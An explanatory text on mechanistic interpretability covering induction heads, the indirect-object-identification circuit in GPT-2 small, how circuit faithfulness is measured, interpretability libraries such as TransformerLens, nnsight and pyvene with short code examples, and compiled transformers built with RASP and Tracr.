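Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them during training. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a normal model's. On 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model scored 15.1%.

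Both models were weak at many of these tasks, and the main comparison used only one training run of each. The experiment suggests that few-shot learning can develop without a sudden burst of induction heads, but it doesn't show that few-shot learning can develop with none, because the altered model kept a few.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added passages of repeated random tokens to the training data. This made induction heads more active but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance. Removing the top induction heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. Some of those induction heads may also have carried function vectors, as in Yin and Steinhardt's first comparison.

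### Which part of the lesson holds up

The induction-head mechanism is well supported. In two-layer attention-only models, researchers can derive the heads' behaviour from the weights. Barez and colleagues consider the principle the same in larger models, though the details are more complex. GPT-2 has a second mechanism, which is one reason to check each model separately.

Induction heads matter for verbatim copying and for predicting later tokens in a text, and they are essential on some artificial tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting patterned sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The claim that induction heads drive most few-shot learning in large models doesn't fit later evidence from standard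 transformers.

A model's architecture affects how much it relies on induction heads. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied 3-billion-parameter models that reuse or duplicate layers. Removing induction heads hurt these models' few-shot performance more than it hurt a standard model's. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), by contrast, models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and had 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in the ordinary models.

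Students could see the narrower role by adding one step to the usual notebook. After ablating the induction heads on repeated random tokens, they could ablate the same heads on country–capital prompts, first in Pythia-70M and then in Pythia-2.8B. Going by Yin and Steinhardt's results, if students leave the function-vector heads intact, the larger model should lose little more accuracy than it would from losing random heads.

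## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's behavior on the task to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of the 26 are induction heads, but they serve a different function here than on repeated text.

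### The task and its score

In the example, Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates like this one, with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since a sentence like this can also continue with a word such as "the". The logit difference therefore measures how strongly the model favours one name over the other, but not how likely it is to produce a name at all.

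For a patching experiment, a student could use "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the corrupted prompt, to which the answer is "John". Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run moves the difference to −1, the normalised score is

$$\frac{-1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = \frac{1}{5} = 0.2$$

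so the head restores a fifth of the gap. A head that moved the difference to −3 would score −0.2, which means that it pushes against the right answer. GPT-2 small has heads like that too.

Wang and colleagues used a different kind of corrupted prompt, with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average output over such prompts from the same template. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar.

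### Seven kinds of head

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the repeated one and saying the other. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads do roughly this. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Role | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
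| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The last word | Collect the signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
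| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The last word | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The name mover heads copy names. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the internal representations of names by these heads' output-value matrices, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

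The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Random new names in the same positions left only the position signal, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names kept the name signal but reversed the position signal, and the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. With $S_{\text{pos}}$ and $S_{\text{tok}}$ equal to 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one (and $S_{\text{tok}}$ equal to 0 for random names), the results roughly fit

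$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Position matters more than the name, and it seems to be relative, since adding text before the names changed almost nothing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to divide the two signals between whole heads in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the name to head 8.10, though directions within the heads separated the signals better.

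On repeated text, the induction heads would raise the logit of the word after the first "John", but here later heads use their output as part of the position signal. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how. They also left the MLPs out of the circuit. Removing any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but removing all of those together made the model prefer the wrong name.

### From attribution to path patching

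A student can find most of these heads by working backwards from the output. Direct logit attribution first picks out the three name movers, which raise the logit for "Mary", and the two negative heads, which lower it. Their attention patterns then show that they attend from the last word to the names. These patterns suggest what the heads copy, but don't explain why they attend to Mary rather than John.

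Activation patching helps find where that choice comes from. The clean and corrupted prompts above differ only in the giver's name, so patching the residual stream at that position in an early layer restores the answer completely. In layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads move the information to the last word. A heatmap of patching scores should therefore show the important position shifting from the giver's name to the last word around those layers.

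Suppose that patching head 8.6 also has a large effect. The patch changes what every later component receives from 8.6, so the head might be writing to the logits itself or changing where a name mover looks. Path patching tells these possibilities apart by changing what one head, the sender, contributes to one chosen destination, the receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a prompt with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
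2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the unrelated prompt, while holding every other head at its original output. Record what reaches the receiver, which could be a name mover's query.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

MLPs are recomputed in the second step, so a "direct" path can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads. The method finds the name movers and negative heads again when the receiver is the logits. It finds the four S-inhibition heads when the receiver is the name movers' queries, and patching all four makes the name movers attend less to Mary and more to John. Two more rounds find the earlier duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

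*The Same But Different* (2024) points out that path patching only identifies important heads. To determine what a head does, a student also needs attention patterns and tests like the copying score.

### Why ablation misses the name movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cutoff they admit was arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, and the rest are a mixed group. A student who relied on ablation alone could conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they contribute more to the right answer than any other heads. The student can catch this mistake by repeating the direct attribution after the ablation, which shows that other heads' contributions change.

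Such compensation, or self-repair, also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in factual recall. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it on ordinary text in several model families and sizes. The repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts, and it sometimes overcorrected.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the negative heads, on ordinary web text and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating itself. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so 10.7 suppresses it even though it is the right answer.

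The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. For about 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the weights show that when head 10.7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head looks harmful on IOI prompts but reduces the model's loss overall, which cannot be learned from IOI prompts alone.

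Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. Without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the two negative heads push down on "Mary" less. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads instead attend more to the names when the name movers aren't copying them. Wang and colleagues had guessed that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

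### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted more than one test because of the backup heads. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and $F(M)$ is the average for the full model.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small. The circuit and the model should respond alike when both lose the same parts.
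- **Minimality:** for every component in the circuit, there is some set $K$ whose removal makes that component matter. A component that never matters doesn't belong.

A hypothetical model has three heads, A, B and D. Either A or B is enough to produce a logit difference of 4, having both adds nothing, and D has no effect.

| Proposed circuit | Logit difference | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
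| A | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing A leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0, while the full model still has B and stays at 4. In the second circuit, removing B alone changes nothing, but B becomes essential once A is removed, so B passes the minimality test. D makes no difference in any combination.

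The real circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, with a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56. It also passed the minimality test, though for two backup heads the largest change found was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The circuit was weakest on completeness. It matched the full model well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads from both, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

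Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit with 13 heads and no backup or negative heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was clearly incomplete. A student who checked only faithfulness would have picked the simpler circuit and missed half the heads.

### How the method changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablation methods. Scores rose when they ablated the connections between heads instead of whole heads. Scores fell when the replacement values came from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average, or when the ablation covered every token position. Ablating connections at specific token positions,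 the method closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which also gives the lower result on the real data. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

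Some of these choices determine which behavior the researcher is explaining. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the heads that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that a task isn't fully defined until the researcher has specified the ablation.

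Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the 26-head circuit fails to reproduce most of GPT-2 small's errors, which an average logit difference does not show. With average replacement values, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. With values from single corrupted prompts, it reproduced more of the errors (40.6%) but fewer of the correct answers (91.2%). Adding 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss on the correct answers.

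GPT-2 small gets only 225 of the 26,000 prompts in a test set for this task wrong, so these errors barely affect an average over the set. They matter to anyone using a circuit to find out why a model fails, because the original circuit usually answers those prompts correctly.

### Other prompts

The three-step algorithm leads to a prediction that students can test. If both names are repeated, crossing out repeated names leaves none. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, for example that Mary was tired, before the part where John gives something away. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The circuit had helped them find a real weakness, but the model still favored the right name about 77% of the time, even though the algorithm gives no answer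 for these prompts. The algorithm therefore at best summarizes what happens on the original templates.

Even within those templates, the mechanism seems to vary. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits grouped by the order of the names, and heads received different signals in each group. This fits Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that the circuit was more faithful on prompts where the giver's name comes first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on small changes in wording.

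Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the task further, for example by using three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions. Of seven pairs of circuits in GPT-2 small, six worked in only one direction and one worked in neither. When a pair works in only one direction, one mechanism may simply include the other, so the pair that failed both ways is the best evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit found on a mixture of two unrelated tasks can be faithful to both. A circuit's good score on a varied set of IOI prompts therefore doesn't show that the model has a single IOI mechanism.

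### IOI in larger models

Mueller and colleagues tested whether automated methods can find IOI circuits in four models. One of the best methods, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching connections one at a time. Its benchmark score measures how far its circuits are from matching the model's logit difference, averaged over circuits of many sizes, and 0 is the best score.

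| Model | Prompts completed correctly | EAP-IG's distance from the model | Random circuits' distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 0.01 | 0.74 |

An answer counted as correct only if the right name was the model's top choice among all tokens, so a reasonable "the" would count as wrong. The larger models' lower accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean they confuse the names. Accuracy figures for this task are generally hard to compare. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues got by comparing only the two names.

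The distances are encouraging because the same method works about as well on Llama as on GPT-2 small. They don't show that Llama has a compact circuit, since 90% of the range of sizes consists of circuits with more than a tenth of the model's connections. They also don't show what the components do. Mueller and colleagues tested the position and name signals only in GPT-2 small, where the relevant heads were already known.

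Evidence about the mechanism in other models is partial. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the names. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in GPT-2 medium. Franco and colleagues traced IOI in Gemma-2 2B and used a language model to describe the signals between components. By their test, 31% of the signals had a meaningful description, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small. When they gave models IOI prompts in several languages, the same components took part but often used different signals for each language.

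In the tests by Rai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same difficulty as GPT-2 small with changes to the task. Only 3 of their 14 pairs of circuits worked in both directions. Larger models do the task, and researchers can find the parts that matter, but nobody has published as detailed an account for a larger model as the one for GPT-2 small.

### What students can do with it

Few published circuits come with as much detail as the IOI circuit, so even someone who doubts that finding circuits leads anywhere can learn from it. *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video with three of its discoverers, described it as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. Wang and colleagues also published their code and the test their circuit failed. Students can use the circuit to practice explaining how circuits work. According to *Can Language Model Agents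 be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), this still largely requires people, although finding circuits is increasingly automatic.

GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, so students can also find many of the circuit's flaws themselves. They can remove the name movers and see other heads take over their role, repeat Mary's name in the prompt, compare the two name orders, or compute faithfulness in two ways and get different results. Students who find 26 heads too many to start with can begin with *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), which studies a much simpler version of the task in small models.

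The main drawback of using this circuit as an exercise is that the answer is well known. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit from memory, including the numbers of two name mover heads, though it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. A student can get the same description from an AI assistant without running any experiment. Finding the circuit's errors on a new template would be a better assignment, since the student would have to run the model.

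## How TransformerLens and similar libraries picture a transformer

The experiments on GPT-2 small's attention heads depend on reading or changing activations in the middle of a run. Ordinary model code makes this awkward because it returns the final logits and discards most intermediate results. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens to make this easier after leaving Anthropic, which had an internal tool for the same purpose. The project page directs newcomers to ARENA's exercises, which use the library, so many students first see the inside of a transformer through TransformerLens.

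### A head ablation in a few lines

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
pattern = cache["blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"]
heads, labels = cache.stack_head_results(return_labels=True)

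def silence(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 9] = 0
    return z

edited = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", silence)])
```

The first lines load GPT-2 small and rewrite its weights in a way explained below. `run_with_cache` runs the prompt once and returns the logits and a cache of activations from the whole run. Each activation's name gives its location. `blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention patterns in layer 9 (counting from zero), and `blocks.9.hook_in` holds the residual stream entering that layer. The names are the same for Llama and Pythia, so most of a notebook written for one model works on another.

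`stack_head_results` returns a separate output vector for each of the 144 heads. Ordinary code never computes these vectors, because it multiplies all the heads in a layer by one large output matrix. The helper `logit_attrs` then turns the vectors into direct logit attribution scores for "Mary" over "John".

The last lines use a hook, a function that runs when the model computes the named activation and can replace its value. This one sets the output of head 9.9, a name mover, to zero. To do activation patching instead, a student would have the hook return a value saved from another prompt.

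The axes of `z` are prompt, position, head and entry. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) contains a warning that losing track of such axes is the biggest source of bugs. By default, the library puts a start-of-text token before most prompts, so position 0 is usually not the first word.

### The bridge in TransformerLens 3

Until this year, the TransformerLens developers rewrote every model family in their own transformer code, a class named `HookedTransformer`. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this made new models slow to add, and that any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. Version 3, released in April 2026, has a `TransformerBridge` that keeps the standard implementation from Hugging Face, the main public hub for open models, and attaches TransformerLens names to it. At release it supported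 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. `HookedTransformer` still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version. The bridge couldn't spread a model over several GPUs at first, but the TransformerLens repository page, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, lists multi-GPU support as a later addition.

Old activation names mostly still work too, but some can mislead. In older notebooks, `blocks.0.attn.hook_result` held one vector per head. On the bridge, it is an alias for the output of the whole attention layer, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*. The same page describes `attn.hook_out` both as the attention layer's output and as the residual stream after that output has been added, which can't both be right. A student can tell which is correct by comparing the activation with the residual stream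 before and after the layer.

The biggest change is that the bridge doesn't modify the weights unless the student calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, whereas `HookedTransformer` rewrote them on loading. The same model can therefore make identical predictions in an old notebook and a new one even though its internal values differ.

### Folding and centring

GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a scale $s$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias (I leave out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

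$$\hat x = \frac{x-\bar x}{s}, \qquad s=\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\big((x-\bar x)^2\big)}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x)=\hat x\odot w+b$$

The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $B$. Since $w$ and $b$ no longer change after training, the two steps can share one matrix and one bias:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W+B=\hat x\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W\big)+\big(B+b\,W\big)$$

Folding stores the bracketed terms in place of $W$ and $B$. For example, suppose $\hat x=(1,-1)$, $w=(2,\,0.5)$, there are no biases, and a column of $W$ is $(3,4)$. The original layer computes $1\cdot2\cdot3-1\cdot0.5\cdot4=4$. The folded column is $(6,2)$, which also gives $6-2=4$. The library then subtracts the column's mean, leaving $(2,-2)$. The result is still 4 because the entries of $\hat x$ always sum to zero. The second weight is larger than the first in the original column, smaller after folding and equal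 in size after centring, so a student's conclusion about which dimension a layer "mostly reads" can depend on which version of the weights they open.

Compatibility mode makes three more changes.

| Step | What it does | What stays the same | What looks different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm | Moves $w$ and $b$ into the next layer | Logits, queries, keys, neuron activations | Weights, and the stored output of LayerNorm |
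| Centre writing weights | Removes the mean from everything added to the stream | Logits | The residual stream and each component's output |
| Centre the unembedding | Makes the logits average zero | Probabilities and differences between logits | Every single logit |
| Fold value biases | Moves each head's constant output into the layer's bias | The attention layer's total output | Each head's values and output |

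Centring the weights that write to the residual stream is safe because every later layer subtracts the mean. It would change the computation in Llama, whose RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* advises turning off centring when folding RMSNorm. A probe trained on a centred residual stream may give different answers on an uncentred one.

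The value-bias step relies on each head's attention weights summing to 1. A constant $b_V$ in a head's values therefore always adds the same vector, $b_V W_O$, to the layer's output, whatever the prompt. The library adds these vectors to the layer's bias:

$$b_O^{\text{new}}=b_O+\sum_{h} b_V^{h}\,W_O^{h}$$

These equivalences hold only when nobody edits the model's activations during a run. The ablation above zeroes head 9.9 after its constant output has been moved to the layer's bias, so the constant remains. With the original weights, the same edit also removes the constant, and the logits may differ. Replacing the head's output with its average avoids this problem because the average includes the constant.

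Small rounding differences can also send a token to a different expert in a mixture-of-experts model. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives this as the reason for unusually variable errors in the logits of one such model, Mixtral.

### When attribution holds the scale fixed

Folding removes $w$ and $b$ but not the division by $s$, which depends on everything in the stream. For direct logit attribution, TransformerLens divides every component's output by the single $s$ saved from the original run. The scores then add up to that run's logits, apart from constant biases, but they don't show how the logits would change if a component were removed.

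Suppose the final stream is the sum of two outputs, A and B, and $u$ is the direction that measures "Paris" minus "Rome":

$$A=(3,-3,3,-3),\quad B=(4,4,-4,-4),\quad u=(1,0,0,-1)$$

Their sum is $(7,1,-1,-7)$, which has mean 0 and mean square 25, so $s=5$. A contributes $6/5=1.2$ to the logit difference and B contributes $8/5=1.6$. If we remove B, $s$ falls to 3.

| Run | Scale | A's contribution | B's contribution | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
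|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| B removed, scale held at 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B removed, scale recomputed | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

In the real run, removing B lowers the logit difference by 0.8, only half of B's attribution score, because A's contribution rises from 1.2 to 2.0 even though A hasn't changed. With $u=(1,-1,0,0)$, B's score would be zero, but removing B would still raise the logit difference from 1.2 to 2.0.

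After an ablation, a student could easily mistake the effect of a change in the final LayerNorm scale for a backup head taking over. Rushing and Nanda found that such changes account for part of the self-repair in language models. It helps to compare the final scale, stored as `ln_final.hook_scale` in a `HookedTransformer` cache, before and after the ablation.

For the logit lens, TransformerLens instead recomputes the scale at each layer. If A came from an early layer and B from a later one, the lens would show 2.0 and then 2.8, so B would seem to add 0.8. Attribution gives B 1.6. Both numbers are correct, but 0.8 is the change in the lens's value between the two layers, while 1.6 is B's share of the final 2.8.

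For a single head the error is often small. If an output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and makes up 1% of its squared length, removing it changes the scale by about 0.5%. In the example, B makes up 64%. The library's notes, *further comments*, suggest that the scale can mostly be treated as constant, except in circuits that make up a good fraction of the stream's length. Tests that remove everything outside a circuit could easily exceed that limit. Attribution graphs rely on a stronger assumption. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers freeze the attention patterns as well as the scale, so that the interactions between features become linear for a specific prompt.

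### Sums, heads and single prompts

The cache makes it natural to think of the model as a sum of separate outputs. GPT-2's residual stream is exactly such a sum, but the outputs aren't independent, because later components read what earlier ones wrote. In some other models, the residual stream isn't a simple sum. TransformerLens' developers note that the original GPT normalises after each attention layer and MLP, so each normalisation rescales everything earlier layers wrote. Mamba models, which the bridge also supports, have no attention heads, and the library's automated model checks don't cover them because those checks assume a transformer's structure.

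Heads also look like natural units partly because there are so few. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and storing a separate output vector for each one takes about 113 megabytes per token, or 1.7 gigabytes for the prompt about Mary and John. Storing one for each of the 144 heads takes less than 7 megabytes for the same prompt. A chart of heads is still incomplete. The IOI circuit leaves out MLPs that the model needs for the task, and its name and position signals separate better along directions inside heads than between whole heads.

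The third habit is to treat one prompt as an experiment. `run_with_cache` accepts a single sentence, and the documentation's examples mostly use one. In its logit lens example, a tiny model is given "Why did the chicken cross the". The word "road" moves from rank 78 to rank 387 and then to rank 6 over the last three readings (counting from 0). A second prompt might not show the same drop to rank 387, so an explanation based on this prompt alone may not generalize. Larger experiments often use templates with a fixed number of tokens, which keeps the positions aligned but can hide variation, such as the effect of name order on the IOI circuit.

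### nnsight and remote models

nnsight works with standard PyTorch models and keeps the names in their original code. This is the same ablation of head 9.9:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

gpt2 = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2", device_map="auto")
with gpt2.trace(prompt):
    gpt2.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 576:640] = 0
    edited = gpt2.lm_head.output.save()
```

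Nothing here is labelled as a head. The student has to know that GPT-2 joins twelve heads of 64 numbers into one vector, and that head 9 occupies entries 576 to 639. The corresponding path has different names in Llama. This approach is less convenient for a beginner, but it shows the model as its developers wrote it and also works on networks that aren't transformers. `.save()` keeps a value after the block ends.

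*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how nnsight records the code inside the `with` block as a graph of operations, instead of running it line by line, and merges the graph with the model's own computation. With `remote=True`, nnsight sends the graph to run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded and shares them among researchers. In one example, setting three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to 10 made the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie".

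NDIF's developers wanted to make larger models easier to study. In their survey of interpretability papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Patching remotely through NDIF was faster than patching locally for models with at least 3 billion parameters. NDIF can't provide access to the weights of closed models such as Claude.

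Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared the libraries on one machine. An earlier version of TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, while nnsight took 6, probably because TransformerLens converted the weights first. Patching took about a third of a second in both, so a student has little reason to choose between them on speed.

### pyvene and learned directions

In pyvene, a student specifies an intervention's layer, component and kind of change in a short configuration. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) designed the library so that researchers can save and share interventions, chain several or train them. In one example, they patched activations from "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is" into "The capital of Spain is", and "Italian" appeared among GPT-2's top five predictions.

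A trainable intervention can search for a direction in the residual stream, instead of using a head or a neuron. The direction should change the answer as predicted when the student swaps it between two prompts. Wu and colleagues used this method in Pythia-6.9B to look for the direction that carries gender in sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". Swapping the learned direction changed the pronoun at only some layers and positions, while a linear probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere. The probe detected gender in many places where this intervention gave no sign that the model used it.

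This encourages students to start with a hypothesis about a variable and then look for where the model stores it. But training rewards any direction that produces the desired answer, so students should test the direction they find on prompts that weren't used in the search.

### How much the library shapes the student

None of the papers or documentation for these libraries measures what students learn from them. PatchLens users followed their tutorial's examples closely, so it's plausible that someone who starts with TransformerLens will look for heads first and someone who starts with pyvene will look for variables. But a course's exercises probably matter at least as much as its software, and ARENA's students spend much of their week on attention heads whichever library they use.

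An instructor could easily test one part of this by giving students the vectors A, B and $u$ and asking what happens to the logit difference when B is removed. Students who answer 1.2 have probably assumed that the fixed scale is part of the model.

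## Compiled transformers and other models with known answers

A teacher may know a network's task, features or mechanism before a student examines it. People often call all three "ground truth", but each lets the teacher check different things.

| Known in advance | Example | What a teacher can check |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Modular addition | Whether the network's answers are right |
| The features | The toy superposition network | Whether a method finds the true features |
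| The mechanism | A compiled transformer | Whether an explanation of the network is right |

To mark an explanation of a network right or wrong, a teacher has to know the network's mechanism, and the surest way to know it is to build it in. Knowing the correct outputs isn't enough, because researchers can agree that 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113 and still disagree, as they do, about how a trained network computes it.

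### A programming language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts from sequences with one value per token, such as the tokens themselves and their positions. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 or testing whether a token is "x", act on each value separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions, as an attention head does.

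`select` compares a query at every position with a key at every position and returns a grid of trues and falses, called a selector. `aggregate` then averages the values that each row of the grid selects. For example, `select(indices, indices, <=)` selects each position and everything before it. With three tokens and the values 10, 20 and 30, the result is

$$\mathrm{aggregate}\left(\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\,[10,20,30]\right)=[10,15,20]$$

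RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It lets a position read later tokens, which GPT-like models can't do, so *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines RASP-L, a restricted version in which information flows only forwards.

### Compiling one program by hand

The compiler in *Tracr* turns RASP programs into weights. Its main example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", including the current one:

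```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler first builds a graph of the operations and lists the values each sequence could contain, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed. It translates each operation separately, turning the first line into an MLP and the other two into an attention head, and assigns these parts to layers. It then gives every sequence its own directions in the residual stream and writes out the matrices.

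Here the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start at zero.

If we write the MLP by hand, one neuron is enough. It reads the dimension for the token "x" with weight 1 and writes to `is_x` with weight 1.

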